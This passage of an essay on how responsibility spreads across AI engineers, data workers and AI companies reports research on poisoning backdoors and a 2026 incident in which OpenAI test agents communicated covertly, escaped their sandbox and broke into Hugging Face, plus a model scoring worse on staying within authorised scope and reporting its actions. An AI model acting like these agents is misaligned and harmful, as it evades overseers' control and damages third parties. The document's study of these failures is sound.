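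Suchman's team tried this at a large law firm. The attorneys described the staff who coded documents for a database as doing mindless work that the firm could automate or send elsewhere. The team visited these workers, on a floor the attorneys rarely went to, and found that coding took a good deal of interpretation. The team then worked with them to design a prototype that would remove some of the tedium and leave the judgement to them. Meanwhile, senior managers were considering moving the coding to the Philippines. The researchers told the firm how much skill the work required, though Suchman doubts that their presentation alone could have changed the managers' minds.

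In the hiring case, engineers could follow this approach without foreseeing every use of their model. They would spend some time with the retailer's recruiters and learn that managers read only the top twenty names, so a one-point difference could keep someone from getting an interview. They still couldn't make managers read further, but they could show close scores as ties or warn the retailer about the cut-off.

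Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to put the idea into practice. The easiest keeps the division of labour and lets each team add what it knows to a model card that travels with the model. A more demanding version has customers ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether data workers received fair pay, and back up the answers with contracts. In the most radical version, developers give up modular production and build software with the people it will affect. Their example, a patient intake form for community health workers in North Carolina, took 19 months of weekly meetings and six more months of biweekly ones, which few commercial firms would pay for.

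The interviews did not test any of these proposals. Located accountability is also vague about how much an engineer must find out and who is responsible if everyone has been attentive and the harm happens anyway. It is more useful as a way of working than as a rule for dividing duties.

### Other early interviews

Developers gave similar answers before large language models became widespread. Those who took part in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with users. They mostly saw their own responsibility as meeting contracts, customers' expectations and regulations. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

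Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private firms. The practitioners thought that laws, employers and clients set the terms of a project, and that users and the machines shaped what happened after release. Orr and Davis call this pattern ethical dispersion. Some of the trust in others had little basis. For example, one participant relied on the company's motto as an ethical guide but could not remember what its letters stood for.

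Unlike many of Widder and Nafus's participants, the Australian practitioners accepted some responsibility themselves. Clients could set goals but often did not understand the technology, so practitioners had to make technical decisions that nobody else could check. The two groups may differ because several of the Australians built systems for particular clients or purposes, while many of Widder and Nafus's participants made general components for strangers.

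For *Many hands make many fingers to point*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed a wider group of 26 people from AI research, law and policy. The interviewees said that spreading design, deployment and regulation across many parties hinders accountability and leaves users who lack technical knowledge unable to challenge a system that affects them. Slota and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems that people can question and adjust in use. Because many of the interviewees were commenting from outside engineering, the study is better evidence that experts recognise the problem than that engineers avoid the work.

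### Engineers who build with language models and agents

Awareness has grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, and testing for bias often depended on one enthusiast. In studies since 2023, more teams have routine procedures, and companies employ specialists for the work.

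Part of this change could come from whom researchers chose to interview, since people who specialise in fairness will know more about it. A follow-up by Vaast, described by Deng and colleagues, avoids some of this problem because it returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. Those practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Employers' support has not kept up with this shift, and more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

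AI agents, a newer kind of product, involve more parties. An agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, often with other software as its tools. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and explained that he could make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible but that the rest was up to the organisation. Another developer's team had to work around a security flaw in a tool their agent depended on, because the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. Both teams belonged to the same company, and a fix would probably be harder to get from a different company.

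The IBM developers also did a lot of safety work. Fourteen had added checks on whether an agent completed its task correctly, and nine had restricted which data or tools it could use. They prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, its users' trust or legal compliance, and paid less attention to distant effects such as job losses. They disagreed about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent a tool and was ready to blame the office worker who used it, while another thought it wrong to fire an employee over something the agent did.

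In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe and Shadbolt (2026) found hesitation among 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations about treating a language model as a teammate, especially when they could not justify who would be responsible for the outcome. The question of responsibility came up while they were still deciding what role to give the model, which is a good time to ask it.

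### What people say and what they do

Interviews show how engineers understand their job and which reasons they find acceptable, but they are poor evidence of how often engineers act on those reasons. The count of 15 IBM developers includes only those who brought up limited ownership in conversation. The other 20 did not necessarily accept responsibility for everything, so 15 of 35 is not the share who refuse responsibility.

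The people who agree to be interviewed may also be unusual. Orr and Davis warn that those who declined might have answered differently, and Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of agents. The interviewer in that study was an IBM employee at the time, which could have made participants more open or more careful. The story of the garment workers comes from one engineer, and the client may have left for reasons she never learned.

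Researchers seldom check such accounts against what engineers do, though they could watch teams at work or compare the accounts with release records and the time engineers take to fix reported faults. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry (questioning people while observing them at work), and two ran controlled experiments. Huising and Silbey saw how the safety coordinators at Eastern University settled the drain question because they had spent years observing them, but very little research on AI engineers involves that kind of observation.

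### Evasion or an accurate description?

Engineers who say that safety is someone else's job may be evading a duty, or they may be correctly describing what they can control. They are mostly right about the final use of a general component. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that even the organisation using a system may not know its risks, because suppliers keep information confidential or do not realise they have created a risk, and because some risks appear only when components interact. An engineer who makes one of those components usually knows even less about the risks of the finished system. Telling that engineer to prevent age bias in hiring would fail Porter and colleagues' condition that a party must be able to carry out its task.

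But the engineer can still do something. The face-detection team could not control its users either, but it made one kind of misuse harder. The translation engineer could have tested his demo for bias and published the results with it. The technical lead who wanted fewer customer conversations has a weaker excuse, because Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who chose not to know.

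There is little evidence of bad faith. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts and was not trying to escape blame. Such statements are boundary work even when sincere. When an engineer has no time to test for bias, the managers who plan the week are more at fault than the engineer.

Outside demands also seem to shape what engineers count as their job. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in Deng and colleagues' review that compared practitioners' concerns, and many European practitioners attributed their awareness of such issues to EU data protection law. Personal data can be as hard to follow through a chain of components as age bias, so privacy probably ranks first more because of the law than because of what engineers can see.

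## What can data workers be responsible for?

The engineers in these interviews mostly passed responsibility downstream, to clients and users. Data workers are upstream of the engineers, and their choices also affect what a model does. In the hiring case, data workers may have given higher scores to CV summaries that sounded energetic. Whether they should be held responsible for that depends on how much of the scoring was their decision.

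### How a worker's score gets into a model

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, has published the details of one labelling project, including its instructions to workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how data workers compared pairs of chatbot answers to the same request. NVIDIA took the requests from public collections of real conversations, generated the answers with 17 models and filtered out unsafe material. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 workers in 77 countries and regions.

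NVIDIA also wrote the guidelines. Workers rated each answer on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, which the guidelines ranked by importance. Workers then scored each pair of answers from −3, if the first was much better, to 3, if the second was much better. The guidelines covered even small matters of taste, requiring a worker who thought two answers were equally good to choose one anyway, normally the shorter.

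Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA averaged the three scores that were closest together, or dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five workers give 2, 2, 2, 1 and −3. The fifth may have noticed an error that the others missed, but NVIDIA's method keeps the three 2s and discards the fifth worker's score. If only three people had judged the pair and given 2, 2 and −3, NVIDIA would have dropped it. A single vote that neither answer was valid also removed a pair from the data. A lone dissenter could therefore sometimes keep a comparison out of the training data, but had little chance of reversing its result.

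NVIDIA used the remaining pairs to train a reward model, which learns to predict how people would score an answer. Developers can then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model can score far more answers than people could, so a preference in the guidelines also affects answers that no worker saw.

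The contractors had some influence too. Scale AI's workers tended to give firm scores, while Translated's workers more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think the two firms may have trained people differently, though Translated's requests may also have been easier. Developers can also influence the result by choosing whom to hire. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected labellers for GPT-3 who often agreed with each other, and their agreement rate was 76%, compared with 63% among Anthropic's labellers. Selecting for agreement makes the data more consistent, but it could exclude people who notice things that others miss.

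### What a majority vote can fix

Voting works well against scattered mistakes. Suppose three data workers mark each CV summary as strong or weak, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The vote is therefore right 97.2% of the time, which is much better than any of the three alone.

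Now suppose the guideline is wrong for 5% of the summaries, perhaps because the developer told workers to treat a plain, formal style as a weakness. In a batch of 1,000, all three workers follow the guideline and make the same mistake on 50 summaries. Voting leaves about 27 mistakes among the other 950, so the batch has about 77. With five workers per summary, the 27 fall to about 8, but the 50 caused by the guideline remain, so adding workers cannot raise accuracy above 95%.

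If one worker dissents and marks the 50 summaries correctly, the other two outvote her every time and the final labels stay the same. Her agreement with her colleagues also falls, so a contractor that measures quality by agreement would think she was careless.

It is even harder to tell whether a particular worker did well when the work is labeling preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no true label to check against. The finished model's performance is available only later, and because it reflects everyone's work, it is a very noisy measure of any one person's effort. A developer who finds that a model is biased will therefore rarely be able to trace the bias to a particular worker.

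### Fixed menus and the risk of a ban

Workers who dissent can also lose their income. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied data work in Venezuela and Argentina between 2019 and 2021. They analysed 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews with data workers, managers and the clients who ordered the data. The Venezuelans worked from home through three online platforms, and the Argentines worked for an outsourcing company, which the paper calls Alamo.

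Many instructions reflected a US point of view. In one task, workers had to sort faces into groups such as "White", "African American" and "Latinx or Hispanic", which made little sense to many of them. One worker, Gonzalo, explained that a client might not count the sentence "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would then mark workers wrong for labeling it that way. The software usually offered a fixed menu of labels, and platform workers could not add or suggest others. In one task on street scenes, the instructions at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not those lying down, and the client later added a label for the second group. A worker from a city where many people sleep outdoors might have noticed the gap immediately.

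The platforms measured accuracy by showing workers the same item twice, mixing in items with known answers, and comparing workers' answers with each other, treating the most common answer as correct. Workers wrote guides in Spanish for their colleagues, partly because the instructions were in English and partly to help everyone give the majority answer. The guides were a sensible way for workers to protect themselves, but they also made the answers less independent, so agreement between workers became a less useful check on accuracy.

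Workers with low scores risked a ban. One worker, Juan, had high accuracy but still lost his account and the money in it, and he never learned why. He believed that asking about it on the platform's chat channel would get someone banned. Platform workers earned about $20 a week on average when Venezuela's minimum wage was around $1 a month, and one used the money to buy her insulin. Contracts and non-disclosure agreements were also in English, so people often signed them without fully understanding them.

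Alamo's employees had a regular salary and managers who could answer questions, but their concerns had to pass through several layers of management and rarely reached the client. Most said they would follow the client's interpretation when in doubt, since the client knew what the system was for. Alamo also recorded every change to the instructions so that it could show an unhappy client that it had produced the data as ordered. These records could also help an investigator tell a worker's mistake from a client's.

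Some trainers held workers responsible for accidents. Cecilia, who labelled images for self-driving cars, was told in training that she had to "think like a machine", and that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car and a self-driving car later crashed into a police car, the mistake would be hers. This is partly fair, because anyone who takes care can recognise a police car. But the client decides whether a second person checks her labels, and the car's developer decides whether one wrong label can lead to a crash.

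Miceli and Posada found many of the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common each experience was. The instruction documents are stronger evidence because they are what clients sent.

### Faults that surface later

If the people who handle the data cannot question it, its faults may go unnoticed until the system is in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), who worked at Google, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were developing AI for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. The interviews took place between May and July 2020, before the boom in chatbots. The researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which a fault in the data leads to a series of problems downstream. Of those interviewed,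 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more.

The most common cause, affecting 54.7%, was training a model on clean data and then using it in the messy physical world. For example, a drop of oil on a medical image could make the model wrongly detect cancer. In 43.4% of cases the developers lacked expertise in the field they were building for, and 32.1% had trouble because their partners had different incentives. Poor documentation affected 20.8%. The slowest faults took two or three years to appear.

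Most of these faults did not start with careless data workers. One team deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, then learned from wildlife patrollers that its predictions were wrong. Most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. A community health worker in India once collected good data but lost motivation because the pay stayed at 3,000 rupees a month regardless of quality. In another Indian project, at least a quarter of doctors' recordings were too short to use, and the developers had to explain to the doctors why length mattered. One researcher gave data collectors immediate feedback on quality and said this made them more careful.

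The percentages are shares of the people interviewed, not of AI projects, and are based on what those people remembered. But the examples suggest that data workers take more care when they know what the data is for and when they are paid properly to collect it.

### Data work in 2026

Data workers now do more than rank chatbot answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-qualified group of data workers that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them work for firms such as Mercor, which began as a recruitment company. About 30,000 professionals use Mercor's platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

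According to the article, a coding model can learn by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs. No such test exists for a good financial analysis or advertisement, so AI developers pay these experts to write detailed criteria for good work in their field, which then serve as the test.

A writer the article calls Katya had lost her content marketing work to AI. She found Mercor through another company's job advertisement, had an interview with an AI, and had to accept a background check and monitoring software. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and criteria for judging an answer. Managers called the customer "the client" and did not tell her who it was or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

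Katya had much more say than the workers who chose from a menu. People like her write part of the guideline, so they can fairly be responsible for whether their criteria describe good work in their profession. But they cannot judge whether the criteria suit a use that nobody has told them about.

Conditions elsewhere are often poor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, criticises the conditions of data workers in the United States, including low wages, unpaid training, unpredictable access to work, unclear performance measures and a lack of mental health protection. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association campaigns for underpaid workers who train AI and moderate content (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Organising can succeed, as it did at Alamo, where workers had regular salaries because they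 had demanded them together.

More than 900,000 freelancers produce training data on Scale AI's platform Outlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with regulators in four European countries. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

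Developers can also have a model do the labelling. Wang and colleagues list two earlier datasets for which GPT-4 replaced human labellers. It gave better labels than poorly supervised people, but it tended to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends the work on data cascades to labels, judgements and synthetic data that models produce. A model can apply a guideline to a million items without tiring, but if the guideline is faulty, it probably won't say so unless someone asks. When a model does the labelling, responsibility for the labels moves to the engineers who chose the model and wrote its instructions.

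### A few hundred harmful examples

Research on deliberately harmful training data suggests that individual data workers can matter considerably for safety despite these constraints. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small number of harmful documents in the training data could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included such documents.

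About 250 harmful documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. This was true even of the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The harmful documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. This backdoor only made the models write gibberish, but in separate fine-tuning experiments, a backdoor made models comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. There too, success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples rather than their share of the data. In some further tests, more training on clean data weakened a backdoor.

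The main experiments concern someone who plants text on the public web. Souly and colleagues add that an attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with fine-tuning data, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be. The models tested were also small by 2026 standards. Still, a developer cannot assume that a contributor is harmless just because they supply a tiny share of the data.

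Ordinary mistakes are not necessarily as dangerous as the harmful examples behind these results, which all taught the model the same thing. Honest mistakes tend to differ from one another and partly cancel out. But if a guideline is faulty, thousands of careful workers who follow it will all make the same mistake.

A worker who knowingly planted harmful data would be to blame by Thompson's standard, because they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The contractor and the developer are mainly responsible for preventing this, and they can record who supplied each item and have a second person review it. Voting gives some protection when workers only rank answers, but not when a single person writes an answer. Testing the finished model may miss a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger phrase appears.

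This threat gives contractors good reason to check who their workers are and review what they submit, but less reason to record how they work. According to Bot Mutiny, the research group DiPLab found that Outlier's tracking data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. The replay would reveal a great deal about the worker but perhaps little about whether an answer was harmful.

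### Care, reporting and what they require

It is fair to expect data workers to apply instructions carefully, not invent data, and report instructions or items that look wrong, because they can do these things. They cannot be responsible for a guideline they did not help write, how the developer combines their scores, or what a retailer later does with the model. Making them responsible for these things would be another case of giving dirty work to the people with the least standing.

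Even reporting a problem requires someone to receive the report. In NVIDIA's project, workers could flag unsuitable tasks, and Scale AI had a "speak up" line for anonymous concerns. Scale AI's own support team reviewed these concerns, so Scale AI would still have had to pass any doubts about the guidelines on to NVIDIA. One of the Venezuelan platforms let workers add comments to some tasks, which is a simple way to collect objections from the people who know the items best. Scores cannot replace such comments, because when an instruction is clear but wrong, workers agree with each other and the data looks excellent to the developer.

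Many reports will come from misunderstandings, and reading them all would cost money. A contractor could group similar reports and forward those that several workers raise independently, plus any that describe a serious danger.

Workers also need protection. A contractor could leave disputed items out of a worker's accuracy score and promise not to ban anyone for an honest report. An association could pass on concerns without naming the people who raised them. AI statutes rarely mention data workers, so for now this protection would have to come mostly from contracts, employment law and pressure from clients.

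Finally, workers need to know something about the purpose of their work to be responsible for it. At Alamo, managers had to persuade workers to photograph their own identity documents for a client's project, but a non-disclosure agreement kept the managers from explaining the client's plan. Clients may have good reasons to keep their names and products secret, but they can usually describe the general use. In the hiring case, the developer may not have known that a software firm would use its model to rank job applicants. It could still have told the contractor's workers that their scores would teach a model to judge how people present themselves, and that other firms might use the model to make decisions about those people. A worker could then have asked why energetic language should earn a higher score. If the contractor had passed the question on and the developer had ignored it, the worker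 would have done all that anyone could reasonably ask, and the developer could no longer claim ignorance.

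## Who is responsible for safety inside an AI company?

If a data worker's question about energetic language did reach the model developer, someone there would have to decide what to do with it. A large developer has many teams, and several could reasonably think the question was for another team.

### How developers divide the work

Safety work roughly follows the stages of making a model. The pretraining team chooses and filters the text a model first learns from. The fine-tuning team, which many companies call post-training, decides which behaviour to reward, partly using scores like the contractor's. Evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The security team protects the weights and the computers that run the model. Policy staff write the rules for customers and help write the company's safety framework, which sets out the dangers to test for and the safeguards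 required. Product teams add the last safeguards, such as standing instructions to the model and filters on what users can ask.

Most of these teams could have contributed to the hiring tool's age bias, and each could truthfully say that another had more control. The pretraining team may have kept text that links age with slowness, and the fine-tuning team may have rewarded energetic summaries. The evaluators may have tested for bias in the model's conversation but not in its rankings. Policy staff may have allowed its use in hiring if customers ran their own tests.

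This is the problem of many hands within one company, but here the chief executive can give one team the task and the authority to carry it out.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff assesses how capable a new model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to an OpenAI technical report from August 2026. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety, and the company announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In both arrangements, which Abbott would call advisory control, the staff who test a model provide evidence and advice, and senior executives decide.

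Safety advice can affect whether a company releases a model. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not quite meet its standard for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product the following month. The evidence came from two internal evaluations, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, attributes to the company's safety head, Saachi Jain. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor on both.

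Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The journalist Jasper Jackson thought the decision looked right but that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. Outside auditors could check the evidence, though a company usually decides what they may see.

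A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). An employee who wants to stop a training run can no longer cite that pledge to managers.

### Staff who have to persuade

Research on an earlier generation of staff shows how hard that persuasion can be. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, examined the work of people whom technology companies had hired to take charge of ethics, and called them "ethics owners". In corporate language, the owner of a project coordinates it across departments and answers for its progress, but does not necessarily control the people who do the work.

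Metcalf and his co-authors described three industry beliefs that shaped the work of ethics owners. The first was that talented engineers could resolve ethical questions on their own, which left little room for other kinds of expertise. The second was that ethical problems have technical solutions, which put ethics owners under pressure to supply checklists and tools. The third was that the market sets the limits, so ethical measures had to be compatible with making money. An ethics owner who accepted all three would fit in easily but could rarely tell a team to abandon a product.

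*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) examines the work of staff who had to bring AI ethics into product development. Their companies had published principles, but these often had little connection with what teams did. It identifies three obstacles. Teams organised their work around product launches, and raising a problem late could delay one. Companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, but ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned what teams were building. Ethics staff therefore relied on personal persuasion and took a personal risk when they objected, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

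The safety coordinators at Eastern University faced similar difficulties, but they had the backing of a legal settlement and an inspector who would return, whereas the ethics staff mostly had only their company's published principles.

Safety teams at leading developers now have more resources, and their tests produce the numbers that ethics staff lacked. But independent researchers have published little about how these teams work day to day. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own documents and former employees.

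One of those people is David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. That is close to the first obstacle that Ali and colleagues found, although it is only one person's account.

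### Four functions in the EU's code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is meant to make these roles less dependent on persuasion. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its safety chapter covers the "systemic risks" of the most capable models, meaning harms that could spread widely through society. These include help with cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model.

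Signatories agree to allocate four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces these risks. The code suggests a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It should belong to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or of product, and they pass parts of it down to their managers.
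- **Support and monitoring** means helping with the risk work and checking it as it happens. The executive in charge, perhaps a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means giving the board or a similar body an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate. An internal audit department can do this, with outside help where appropriate.

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who report concerns.

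Separating risk ownership from monitoring is probably the most useful part. A head of research who owns the risk cannot treat safety as another department's problem, and the success of the person who monitors them does not depend on the next launch. The separation also places monitoring staff among the executives, a position the ethics owners of 2019 generally lacked.

OpenAI's board committee fits the oversight role, and its Safety Advisory Group does some of the monitoring. Yet a company can fill all four roles without making clear who should interrupt a test when an alarm goes off at night. The code mostly concerns senior roles and standing processes, but on-call staff made the decisions that mattered in the summer of 2026.

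### A break-in during testing

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, which makes it a supplier to much of the AI industry. OpenAI is one of its customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company was measuring the model's hacking ability with a set of exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. It had left out some of the safeguards that its public models have so that the results would show the model's full ability.

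The trouble started during training in May, when agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

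A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. Security staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Two groups of employees had already seen the board, but the information had not reached the leaders who needed it.

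The agents soon built a new message board. Many were stuck on exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between July 10 and 13, they used exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into its systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

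Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not name its owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alarm on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the agents to the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from an AI lab, but that model's safeguards against hacking got in the way, so its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI had left similar safeguards against hacking off the attacking model.

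Several teams' work contributed to the break-in. In training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents that cheated to get their answers, which may have taught them to look for ways around their limits. The evaluation included exercises that no model had solved, and agents rarely gave up on them. The sandbox relied on a shared store that the agents could exploit. ChatGPT's safeguards could have made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer in these tests, but they covered only what customers used.

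OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped using the research model and paused some other training. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false. This means they need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had been unsure before.

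### What OpenAI admits and what California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company over the Hugging Face hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public and endangering it by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

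The two sides agree on more than the language of the complaint suggests:

| Issue | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Some early signals should have led to an earlier response. | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. |
| Safeguards | The tests lacked protections that its public products have. | OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. |
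| Discovery | OpenAI's own alarm and investigation revealed the link, and it then informed Hugging Face. | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. |
| Cause | Training, testing, security and internal communication all had weaknesses. | The company's culture put growth and speed before safety. |
| Cooperation | OpenAI has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the state. | OpenAI withheld details of other incidents from investigators. |

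The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the attorney general's account of what the company told him, and it doesn't show how serious each case was. The lawsuit is a few weeks old, so no court has yet tested the allegations.

OpenAI and California disagree mainly about what the company knew. OpenAI admits that its staff missed the significance of what they saw, while California alleges that the company went ahead knowingly. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and move through the company's own network. By Thompson's standard, ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for the company as a whole, even if no one who decided to resume testing knew everything. It is much harder to establish from the published record whether a culture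 of haste explains the failure.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. His claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This suggests that the problem is technically hard and not limited to one careless company. But each developer chose to run its own tests, so similar failures at other companies do not excuse any of them.

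### Harm before there was a deployer

Neither Hugging Face nor anyone else had bought or installed the model that attacked it, so no fine-tuner, integrator or deployer could have checked it first. A rule making deployers responsible for safety would have left nobody responsible for this incident. A careful release decision would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model.

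The developer is therefore the only party in the supply chain that could have had the task of preventing this harm. It meets most of Porter and colleagues' conditions, since it controlled the test and could observe and stop the agents. Hugging Face could fix its own software flaws but could not have known that the test was taking place. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

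A company's safety framework should therefore cover decisions to start, continue and restart a test, as well as decisions to release a model. OpenAI has moved in this direction by extending its safety evaluations to models it uses only internally.

### Leaving or staying

During the following months, several employees concluded that they could do more for safety elsewhere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October.

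Robinson criticized OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports this criticism and the company's answer that it continues to improve its safety measures. The answer does not really address his objection, since Robinson accepted that OpenAI makes improvements but thought they came after the failures.

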